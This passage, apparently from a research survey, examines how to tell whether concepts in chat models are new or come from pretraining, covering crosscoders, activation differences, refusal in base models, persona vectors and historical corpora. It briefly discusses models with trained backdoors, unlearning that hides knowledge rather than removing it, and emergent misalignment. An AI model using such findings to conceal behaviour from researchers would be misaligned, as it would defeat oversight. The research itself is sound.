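h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)bⱼ + constant

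h_chat(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)cⱼ + constant

Here bⱼ is the latent's direction in the base model and cⱼ is its direction in the chat model. The original version of the crosscoder learns by minimising, on average over many texts,

loss = ‖base error‖² + ‖chat error‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction loss, where each error is the difference between a model's activity and its reconstruction. The last term is the usual L1 sparsity penalty, weighted by λ.

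Both models share the activation fⱼ, so only the lengths of the two directions can show that a concept belongs to one model. If the base model lacks the concept, bⱼ doesn't help to reconstruct anything, and the penalty should shrink it to zero. The decoder-norm test compares the two lengths:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖bⱼ‖, ‖cⱼ‖)]

Δ is 1 for a latent that only the chat model uses, 0 for one that only the base model uses, and ½ for one whose base and chat directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent *chat-only* when Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

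### How the penalty can invent a new concept

The test assumes that a base direction of length zero means that the base model lacks the concept. A small example shows why this can be wrong. Fix a latent's activation at 1, let λ be 0.4, and suppose the concept has a true strength of 0.2 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. The crosscoder chooses the length d of the base direction to

minimise (0.2 − d)² + 0.4d, with d ≥ 0

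The slope of this expression is −2(0.2 − d) + 0.4 = 2d. It is never negative, so the minimum is at d = 0. For the chat model, the same calculation with a strength of 1 gives d = 0.8. Δ is therefore 1, so by this test the base model lacks the concept, even though it has it at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

In this example, the penalty takes 0.2 off each direction's length, so any base direction shorter than that disappears. Somewhat stronger concepts can also fail the test. With a base strength of 0.36, the base and chat lengths are 0.16 and 0.8, so Δ is 0.9 and the latent still counts as chat-only. Minder and colleagues call the loss of the base direction *complete shrinkage*. It is especially misleading for questions about origins, because fine-tuning that only strengthened an existing concept could appear to have created it.

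The second error, *latent decoupling*, occurs when other latents represent the concept in the base model. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with an activation of 1 and two directions of length 1 adds 2λ to the loss. The crosscoder could instead use a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with an activation of 1 and one direction of length 1. This also adds 2λ and gives the same reconstructions, so training does not favor the shared latent. A researcher who then looked only at the chat-only latent would think the concept was new.

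### Testing Gemma's chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues looked for both errors in a crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The decoder-norm test had identified 3,176 chat-only latents. To check them, the researchers developed *latent scaling*, which measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in some other activity y. For each latent, they find the number β that

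minimises Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ)cⱼ − yᵢ‖²

The solution is β = Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ)(cⱼ·yᵢ) / (‖cⱼ‖² Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ)²). They calculate it for the errors and the reconstructions of both models, and then take two ratios:

- **Error ratio:** νᵉ = β(base error) / β(chat error). If shrinkage has removed a concept from the base reconstruction, the concept remains in the base error and raises this ratio. The chat error used here includes the latent's own contribution.
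- **Reconstruction ratio:** νʳ = β(base reconstruction) / β(chat reconstruction). A high value means that other latents are reconstructing the concept in the base model, as in decoupling.

In the shrinkage example, the base error still contains 0.2 of the concept and the chat direction has length 0.8, so the base model's β is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The chat model's β is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The error ratio is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, which is the concept's true relative strength in the base model.

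Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. The second limit is looser because even new latents can overlap with others. Most of the 3,176 latents did not meet both limits. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, and some had error ratios of about 0.5. The latents with the worst ratios were also harder to interpret. The researchers found similar problems in another group's crosscoder and in Llama 3 models.

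They then trained a crosscoder with *BatchTopK*, which replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the n × k largest values of fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) and sets the rest to zero, with k = 100 in this experiment. Without the L1 penalty, training no longer pushes a useful base direction towards zero. The limit also discourages splitting a shared concept into two latents, because they would take up two of the n × k places instead of one.

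The new crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed both tests. To compare equal numbers of latents, the researchers took the 3,176 with the highest Δ. More of these were chat-specific than in the original crosscoder, at every limit they set on the two ratios.

### What the surviving latents represent

One surviving latent responds to requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not to a statement of dislike for French people, while another responds to the statement but not the requests. Others respond when a user asks for a summary or specifies how long an answer should be. These descriptions make the latents more credible, but they don't show that training created them, because autoencoders also find interpretable latents in transformers with random weights.

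About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers between dialogue turns. The base model's training data probably contained few of these markers, so a latent could be new because the marker is new, even if the base model represents the same request in ordinary text.

To test whether the latents affect the chat model's answers, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models:

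1. They recorded the middle-layer activity of both models on 512 conversations.
2. They added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, Σ fⱼ(x)cⱼ, to the base model's activity.
3. They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. They used KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the hybrid's next-token predictions with the chat model's.

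Swapping in the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the chat activity reduced the divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% over the opening tokens. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half of the 3,176 latents, ranked by Δ, reduced it by 50% over the opening tokens, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling identified the influential latents, but Δ didn't.

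This is good evidence that the latents matter to the chat model, but weaker evidence that they are new, because the crosscoder computes fⱼ from both models' activity and the later layers all come from the chat model. The crosscoder also misses a good deal. Over full answers, swapping in the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence slightly more than swapping in the reconstruction did, so some new concepts may have no latent. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an older one that now activates on different inputs.

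### Similar activity, different latents

Comparing raw activity can give the opposite impression, that fine-tuning changed almost nothing. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks and compared each copy's activity with the original model's on the same test examples. Chopra then passed both sets of activity through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and compared the resulting codes, the lists of latent activations. The table gives the average cosine similarity at the end of training:

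| Fine-tuning task | Raw activity, layer 7 | Raw activity, layer 22 | Codes, layer 7 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The two measures can disagree because a large component that hardly varies can hide a change in a small one. Suppose the activity is (10, 1, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 1) afterwards. The cosine similarity between these is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the autoencoder treats the 10 as part of its constant and has one latent for each of the other two numbers, the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is zero.

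Because the autoencoder stays the same, any change in the codes must reflect a change in the model, as Chopra argues. But the codes can exaggerate that change. In this autoencoder, a latent stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so a tiny shift can switch it on or off. The autoencoder may also describe the fine-tuned model's activity less accurately than the activity it was trained on. Adding random changes to the original model's activity, of the same size as those caused by fine-tuning, would show how much the codes diverge for these reasons alone.

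The latents that change may also not match what the model learned. After the inference training, four of the ten latents that Chopra lists as most disrupted in layer 22 concerned computer code, which the task didn't involve. All four copies started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows how further training changes an assistant, but not what first turned a base model into one.

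### When a direction rotates

Fine-tuning can also move a concept to a new direction without otherwise changing it. Suppose the base model represents a concept along a unit vector u, and the chat model represents it equally strongly along v, at an angle θ to u. A latent that reads the old direction now captures only cos θ of the concept. The rest, of length sin θ, is perpendicular to u, so the dictionary needs other latents to describe it.

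For example, the direction for evaluation awareness in the smaller Olmo model turned by about 44 degrees between the base model and the fine-tuned ones. At that angle, almost as much of the concept lies outside the old direction (sin θ = 0.69) as along it (cos θ = 0.72). A dictionary might assign the part outside the old direction to a latent that appears new.

A crosscoder can represent a rotated concept with a single latent, since bⱼ and cⱼ don't have to be parallel. But if it splits the concept into a base latent and a chat latent, latent scaling may miss the error, because it searches the base model only along the chat direction. If nothing else lies along that direction, minimising ‖βv − u‖² gives

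β = u·v = cos θ

When a concept has rotated by more than 60 degrees, the ratio is below 0.5, so the concept could be mistaken for chat-specific even if the base model has it at full strength. A rotation of 73 degrees gives about the same ratio as a concept that points the same way but is 0.3 times as strong. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating apparently exclusive features as hypotheses, even when they come from a BatchTopK crosscoder.

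Researchers can test for rotation by training a new probe on each model. If fine-tuning rotated the whole activation space by a matrix Q, each activation h would become Qh, and a probe with weights W trained on the base model would fail. A new probe could learn the weights WQᵀ and do exactly as well as the old one did before, since WQᵀQh = Wh. When only some concepts have moved, researchers can fit a linear map from the base model's activations to the fine-tuned model's on ordinary text, then check where it sends the base model's directions. If the concept being studied is rare in that text, it has little influence on the fit, so the map may be inaccurate for it.

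### Latents reserved for one model

BatchTopK produces fewer false reports of novelty, but it can miss concepts that are new. Training favours shared latents because each one reduces the error for both models while using one place in the budget, whereas a chat-only latent reduces it for only one model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by dividing the dictionary in advance. Some latents can reconstruct only the first model's activations, some only the second's, and the rest both. The decoder-norm test cannot check the latents reserved for one model, because the design sets their directions in the other model to zero.

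Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the method on artificial activity built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The crosscoder with reserved latents recovered more of the 102 than the other crosscoders did, especially when the dictionary was small. It also generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts placed in a reserved group and latents that matched no concept.

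Even a low rate of false positives matters when new concepts are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 latents are new. A method that detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 40 new latents and about 100 old ones, so fewer than three in ten of the latents it flags will be new.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether features in one real model had counterparts in another. They fitted a linear map between the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, used it to translate a feature's direction from one model to the other, and steered both models. A third language model judged whether the effects were similar. Steering with one Qwen feature increased or reduced agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but the translated version had no similar effect in Llama. The crosscoder found this Qwen feature with every random seed and every size of reserved group they tried.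 It found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism in four of five runs.

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to the direction in Qwen. Llama may still have the concept of agreeing with the party. They also don't say whether Qwen's direction came from explicit training or from its data. Their preliminary comparisons of base models with fine-tuned versions ran into difficulties, so a method that works on two different models may not work on one model before and after fine-tuning.

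### Traces in unrelated text

Researchers can also subtract one model's activity from the other's without training a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models trained to have a particular false belief, preference or other behaviour:

1. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
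2. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activity across the samples.
3. They inserted this average into a prompt designed to make the model name what the activity represents, and recorded the most likely words.
4. They also added a multiple of the average to the model's activity while it answered unrelated questions.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and what it had learned. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "culinary", and steering made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke. An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to each model identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

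The traces show what the fine-tuning was about, but not that it created a concept. A language model can represent baking before anyone teaches it false facts about cakes. The training made that concept become active more readily, even at the start of a text about something else. The researchers suspect overfitting. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along the average difference with the original model's, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested and improved on ordinary text in two.

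Barez and colleagues describe *stage-wise diffing*, a method that separates the effects of new text from those of changes to the model. Researchers train an autoencoder on the base model, then adapt it in three settings: the base model reading the fine-tuning text, the fine-tuned model reading ordinary text, and the fine-tuned model reading the fine-tuning text. They attribute a feature to fine-tuning only if it appears in the last setting alone, which guards against mistaking an unfamiliar subject for a new concept. But fine-tuning could also introduce a concept that becomes active on ordinary text, as these traces do, and the rule would exclude it.

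### Comparing neurons

Another way to avoid errors from a learned dictionary is to compare individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, do this for models with deliberately trained behaviours, including backdoors, which make a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. Each neuron they study contributes its activation times a fixed vector:

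contribution of neuron i = aᵢ(x)wᵢ

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so every neuron has an obvious counterpart in the base model. Researchers can compare the two to see whether fine-tuning changed the vector wᵢ, which determines what the neuron contributes, or only aᵢ, which determines when and how strongly it contributes. Shone and Dunlap find that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining.

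This approach depends on neurons having a reasonably clear function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. A neuron may still contribute the same thing for different reasons. For example, one adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel.

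The finding supports the view that fine-tuning mostly selects and redirects existing concepts. It doesn't rule out new ones, because a new concept could be a new combination of neurons that each behave as they did before fine-tuning, and comparing neurons one at a time would miss it.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The same caution applies to base models, as in Laubrock's experiments on true and false statements.

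### What it takes to call a concept new

Before calling a concept new, researchers should repeat the search with several random seeds and at least two kinds of dictionary. They should also train new probes on the base model at every layer, with control tasks, and test them on text with and without chat markers. A linear map between the models would help to detect whether fine-tuning rotated an existing direction. If steering the base model with a candidate direction produces the behaviour, the model's later layers can already use it. If it doesn't, the concept may still be there, since Ward and colleagues found a direction in a base model that caused backtracking only in the reasoning model.

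These checks can all miss a concept that is present. Researchers can measure how often this happens by testing them on models with deliberately implanted concepts. The 33 narrowly trained models are only partly suitable for this. Their developers know what behaviour they added, but that behaviour may not involve a new concept. For example, a false belief about the right oven temperature can consist entirely of concepts the model already had.

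A better test would be to pretrain three groups of small models on text in which a chosen concept is absent, rare or common, then fine-tune them all on the same examples that require it. A second team would then compare each fine-tuned model with its base version, without knowing which group it came from. If their method is reliable, they should find that the concept is new only in the models whose pretraining text lacked it. Jain and colleagues did part of this when they pretrained a control model on stories without plot twists, but they used it to study how quickly models learned to write twists.

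The fine-tuning data should include plenty of ordinary text. In the narrow fine-tuning experiments, adding an equal amount of ordinary text stopped the agents from reliably identifying even the general aim of the fine-tuning, and broad chat training left little or no trace. A method that works on narrowly trained models may therefore fail on a normal assistant. Mixing in other text can also weaken the implanted concept, as it did for the false beliefs in one Llama model, so researchers would have to confirm that the model had learned it.

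Two further comparisons would measure false positives. Researchers could compare a base model with a copy whose activity they had rotated by a known matrix. The rotation changes every direction but adds no concepts, so any latent the method labeled new would be an error. They could also compare the base model with a copy trained a little longer on the same kind of pretraining text, which would show how many latents to expect the method to label new after ordinary further training. The number of latents labeled new in a chat model would be evidence of new concepts only if it clearly exceeded the numbers from both comparisons.

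## Is a base model free of supervision?

A base model hasn't been post-trained, but its pretraining data can still include supervision. If developers mix example dialogues into the pretraining text, the model learns from them with the same next-word loss as it learns from novels. Researchers who compare a base model with its fine-tuned version usually treat the base model as showing what a model can learn from raw text. If the pretraining text includes such dialogues, the score they measure on the base model is m(X + S, ∅), where X is text that people wrote for one another and S is supervision written out as text. To claim that human writing produced a concept, they need m(X, ∅).

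### Supervision written into the text

According to technical reports cited in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), the developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo pretrained their models partly on instruction data, meaning requests paired with suitable answers. The developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its pretraining data to resemble question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mix by checking how different mixes affected benchmark scores, so labelled test questions influenced the data even if the data contained none of those questions.

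Chatbot conversations can also get into the training data by accident, because people post them on websites that developers later copy. A filter can also change what a model learns by removing text. Suppose a collection of web pages contains 1,000 passages in which someone asks for help with a crime, and the other person helps in 900 and refuses in 100. A filter for unsafe text removes 800 of the helpful replies and none of the refusals. A model that predicts the remaining text well should give a refusal a probability of one half, up from one tenth, although people wrote every passage. Human judgement has shaped the statistics of the data, as it did with ImageNet's photographs.

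Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much task-related training newer base models had already received. They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, adjusting for pretraining computation. The newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more, and the difference between the two groups disappeared. Fine-tuning only some of the older models produced a similar gap between them and the rest.

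The most likely explanation is that the newer models already got much of this practice during pretraining. Some of it may have come from sources other than instruction data, since choosing web pages with many exam questions would have a similar effect. The experiment measured test scores, not internal activity, but it shows that two models called "base" can differ in ways that a round of fine-tuning removes.

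### Base models that refuse

Base models can refuse harmful requests without the post-training that developers use to teach refusal. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

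The researchers also computed a refusal direction for each model from the difference between its mean activity on 32 harmful requests and on 32 harmless ones. When they added this direction to the base models' activity, the models refused over 88% of harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones too. Directions from the chat models also worked in the base models. For Qwen and Gemma, further tests suggested that the base and chat versions relied on the same direction, and the researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism already present after pretraining.

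Readers objected that these might not be ordinary base models. One reader quoted the technical report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, as saying that its developers used earlier Qwen models to "synthesize high-quality pre-training data". According to the same discussion, the developers also used those models to filter the data and included instruction examples. The discussion quotes Gemma 2's report as describing a filter for "unwanted or unsafe utterances".

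Qwen 1.5's pretraining data are not public, but its developers included instruction data when pretraining both the first Qwen and Qwen2, so Qwen 1.5 probably had some too. The Qwen 1.5 base model also easily handled the special markers that separate turns in Qwen's chat format, which ordinary web pages would rarely contain. In contrast, Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until the researchers changed the format. Kissane and colleagues accepted the objection and added it to their limitations.

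One reader replied that such models still only predict the next word. That correctly describes their training loss, but it doesn't show where refusal came from, because the text they learn to predict may include answers that a chat model wrote.

### What the older model settles

LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web data date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The remaining sources, such as books and code, made up less than 10% of the training mixture and were unlikely to contain ChatGPT-style refusals. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a model doesn't need ChatGPT's answers to learn to refuse.

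The base model may not have learned the same kind of refusal, though. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. Steering the base model with its own refusal direction often made it claim that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, and the scoring method counts such a reply as a refusal if it starts with "I cannot". Incompetence can't explain the whole result, because the three models refused an average of 3% of harmless requests, which means LLaMA 1 refused at most about 9%. But the harmless requests covered different subjects from the harmful ones, and some may have been easier to answer.

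Other tests suggested that no single direction accounted for LLaMA 1's refusals, and that chat training had changed more in this model than in the newer ones. Kissane and colleagues point out that LLaMA 1 is also less capable, which could explain the difference without any contamination of the newer models. The LLaMA 1 results also don't show where Qwen's or Gemma's refusals came from, because one model may learn to refuse from human text alone while another learns it mainly from chatbot text.

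Pythia 12B, whose training data are well documented, refused 13% of harmful requests in a further test reported in the discussion. The rate rose to 100% when the prompt began by describing a helpful, polite AI assistant, although many of these refusals were also claims of incompetence. The rate therefore depends heavily on the prompt. One reader suggested that people who work as assistants often refuse harmful instructions, and another that a base model would portray a "henchman" as less scrupulous. Replacing only "assistant" with "henchman" in the prompt would be a simple test of whether the model is drawing on human roles.

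### Persona vectors in the first days of training

Another approach is to look inside a model long before pretraining ends. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) as follows:

1. The model reads a description of a character called Alex, who either has the trait or has its opposite, and then the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet.
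2. The model continues the text. A second language model scores each continuation, and the researchers keep those that are coherent and show the intended character.
3. The *persona vector*, v, is the mean activity over the continuations with the trait minus the mean over those with its opposite.
4. To test the vector, the researchers steer the model on neutral prompts, replacing h with h + cμv/‖v‖. Here μ is the typical length of the model's activity vectors, so c = 0.5 adds a vector half that long.

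The method began to work after about 0.22% of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens. Steering towards evil was close to its full effect by then, whereas humour was still hard to produce at the end of pretraining. Because the method only works on a model that can write coherent text, the directions may have formed earlier. Random vectors of the same length and vectors computed after shuffling the labels on the continuations both had almost no effect. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect as these controls.

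Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the fully post-trained model, though later ones generally worked better. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that persona representations originate in pretraining, which is an assumption of the persona selection model.

The directions changed a good deal during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final counterparts. Most of an early vector therefore lies outside the final direction, and the small shared part could be responsible for the steering. Steering with each part separately would test this. A low similarity is also hard to interpret because the extraction method itself adds variation. Evil vectors extracted from dialogues or stories instead of descriptions had similarities below 0.5 with one another, even within one model, yet all of them made the model write more malicious text.

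The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Persona vectors already worked at its earliest public checkpoint, which comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. Most also worked on the post-trained version, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it. Persona vectors therefore appeared similarly early in both models, but how well they worked after post-training depended on the model and the trait.

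An early checkpoint rules out post-training and anything developers add only later in pretraining, but not supervision that was in the mixture from the start. The first 13 billion tokens are normally a sample of the same mixture as the rest, so if chatbot conversations made up just 0.1% of it, the model would already have been trained on 13 million tokens of them. Researchers would have to search the text OLMo-3 was trained on before that checkpoint to find out whether this happened. Olmo 1.7, an earlier model in the series, had instruction data in its pretraining mix.

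Base models also have the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, which raises the same question. Anthropic found that base models associate this direction with therapists, consultants and coaches, which suggests a human source. But a base model trained on many chatbot conversations might also associate chatbots with the helpful professionals they imitate, so we can't use this association to tell whether the direction came from human text or from chatbot conversations.

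### Models that have read only old text

A model can't have learned from a chatbot if all its text is a century old. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters and a corpus of 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of that corpus comes from books in Harvard's library.

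A collection of old text can contain modern information, because an editor may have added an introduction later or a catalogue may give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise anachronistic phrases and used it to remove documents, but Talkie-1930 still learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. They also avoided transcribing scanned pages with modern AI systems, which sometimes inserted modern facts. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and trained their own tokenizer so that its vocabulary would come from the period.

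Luo and colleagues then tested several historical models on events from Wikipedia's timelines. They counted an event as recalled if the model gave correct information about it that wasn't in the question:

| Instruction-tuned model | Corpus ends | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |

The last column probably understates leakage, because TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of the events that its corpus could legitimately cover. If it recalled leaked events equally well, about 3% of the later events would be in its training data (0.6/20.3). The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall.

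Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their sources. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both facts appeared in long-running publications that the library had dated by their first volume. One was a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882, and the other was the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

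A broader check measures how well the models predict descriptions of later events. TypewriterLM's base version needed an average of 1.24 bits per byte to encode descriptions of events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise after 1913, so the later descriptions weren't inherently harder to predict. Neither check would detect a small amount of modern text about attitudes or manners, which matters more than a stray date for concepts such as sycophancy.

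### Modern teachers for historical models

The developers of both models also trained them to answer questions, which reintroduced modern supervision. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's answers and trained Talkie to prefer the better ones. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller version wrote in lists after this training, like a modern chatbot.

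Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's instruction tuning more tightly by requiring every word in an answer, apart from common function words, to come from a passage written before 1913. But a language model picked the best answers for the first 1,000 examples, and Claude Opus then wrote the questions. The researchers trained TypewriterLM on these examples to write more questions, and a language model again chose which of the resulting question-answer pairs to keep. The selected answers can therefore still reflect a modern model's idea of a good answer, even though the vocabulary rule excludes words like "chatbot".

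Researchers studying a concept's origins should therefore use the base versions, though these have practical drawbacks. In one of Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on conventional transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930. Historical models did best when the researchers scored the likelihood of given answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models at writing their own answers. A method that depends on the model's own writing, like Moskvoretskii and colleagues', may fail for that reason alone. Recording the model's activity while it reads existing letters or stories would avoid the problem.

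A historical model also needs something to be compared with. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. Levine and colleagues came close by training a "modern twin" of Talkie on web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation. But web pages also differ from old books in subject, style and transcription errors, so if the twin had a refusal direction and Talkie didn't, chatbot text would be only one of many possible reasons. A clear refusal direction in Talkie's base version would be easier to interpret, because it would be strong evidence that people's own writing is enough to produce one.

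Some early work looks inside these models. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen turns single neurons in Talkie up or down and asks the model who it is. The answers include an Egyptian "sin-cleanser" and rebellion personified. The project is exploratory and selects answers partly for their strangeness. It doesn't test whether Talkie represents refusal or sycophancy the way modern models do.

### Taking a topic out or putting it in

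Using a historical corpus excludes a whole century of text, though the suspect material may be a small part of it. Researchers could instead remove only that material from a modern corpus, but they would first have to find it, and looking for the documents that most strongly activate a concept is not enough. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on one narrow task. They found latents that contributed to this behaviour and searched a million web documents for related text. The search returned stories about villains and domination, but they concluded that relevant subject matter was not sufficient to produce the behaviour, and that the structure of the answers or phrasing typical of models played an important part.

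Such a search shows what a latent responds to after training. A latent for villains would respond to a villain's speech whether it formed from that speech, from thousands of others, or from a chatbot's summary of them. Retraining the model without the documents would show whether the latent still forms.

Developers can also add a topic to the pretraining data on purpose. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, the added text includes short first- or third-person reflections on documents, graded against a rubric for qualities such as a natural voice. A base model trained this way could represent the intended character before post-training, and someone who didn't know about the added text might think the model learned the character from ordinary web text. An experiment that adds text can show that the text is enough to produce a concept, but not that other models learned the concept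 from similar text.

The available controls differ in what they exclude and in price. Here they are in rough order of strength:

| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any base model | Post-training | All supervision in the pretraining text | Very low |
| Early checkpoint | Also anything added later in pretraining | Supervision mixed in from the start | Low, if the developer saved checkpoints |
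| Base model from before ChatGPT | ChatGPT's answers | Other instruction data, filtering and lower ability | Low |
| Historical model | Nearly all modern text | Leaks, and differences in subject, style and quality | A large corpus and a new pretraining run |
| Removal from a matched corpus | The chosen material, with little else changed | Related text that the filter misses | Several new pretraining runs |

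### Four versions of one corpus

For refusal, the decisive experiment would separate two kinds of text. One is human writing in which people turn down requests, such as letters, novels and workplace conversations. The other is supervision for AI systems, including instruction examples, chatbot conversations and text written by chat models. Researchers would pretrain models on four versions of the same corpus, with both kinds of text, only one of them, or neither. They would replace whatever they removed with documents of similar length, date and subject. If m is the strength of the refusal concept after pretraining, then:

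effect of human refusals = m(human only) − m(neither)

effect of embedded supervision = m(supervision only) − m(neither)

The researchers would also create a fifth corpus by removing the same amount of text at random within each subject, to measure how much the removal itself affects the models. They need this comparison because the filter is probably a classifier trained on labelled examples, and it may discard polite conversation in general. They would then give all the models identical post-training and repeat every measurement with both probes and steering.

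If the human-only models represented refusal as well as the models trained on both kinds of text did, human writing would be enough to learn the concept. If only the models with embedded supervision represented it, finding refusal in an ordinary base model would be evidence of supervision in its data. If either kind of text were enough, the experiment wouldn't show which kind an existing model had learned it from.

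Training fifteen small models, with three random starts on each of five corpora, would take about 3.5% of the compute that OLMo-3-7B's pretraining required. Pretraining takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and all fifteen would take 9 × 10²¹. Models this small might refuse clumsily, as LLaMA 1 did, so the researchers should score inability separately from unwillingness.

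Researchers might also find a refusal direction in the models trained on neither kind of text. A model could assemble one from related material, such as apologies, disagreements and warnings, or the filter could have missed some refusals. Removing the suspect text in several steps, from a tenth of it to as much as the filter can find, would help distinguish these explanations. If missed refusals were responsible, the concept should weaken as fewer refusals remained in the data.

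## Did fine-tuning create the concept or change how it is used?

A base model can have a concept that has little effect on its answers until the model is fine-tuned. For example, Ward and colleagues found a direction in the base model that caused backtracking only in the reasoning model. In such cases, the concept came from the data, though supervision may still account for the behaviour.

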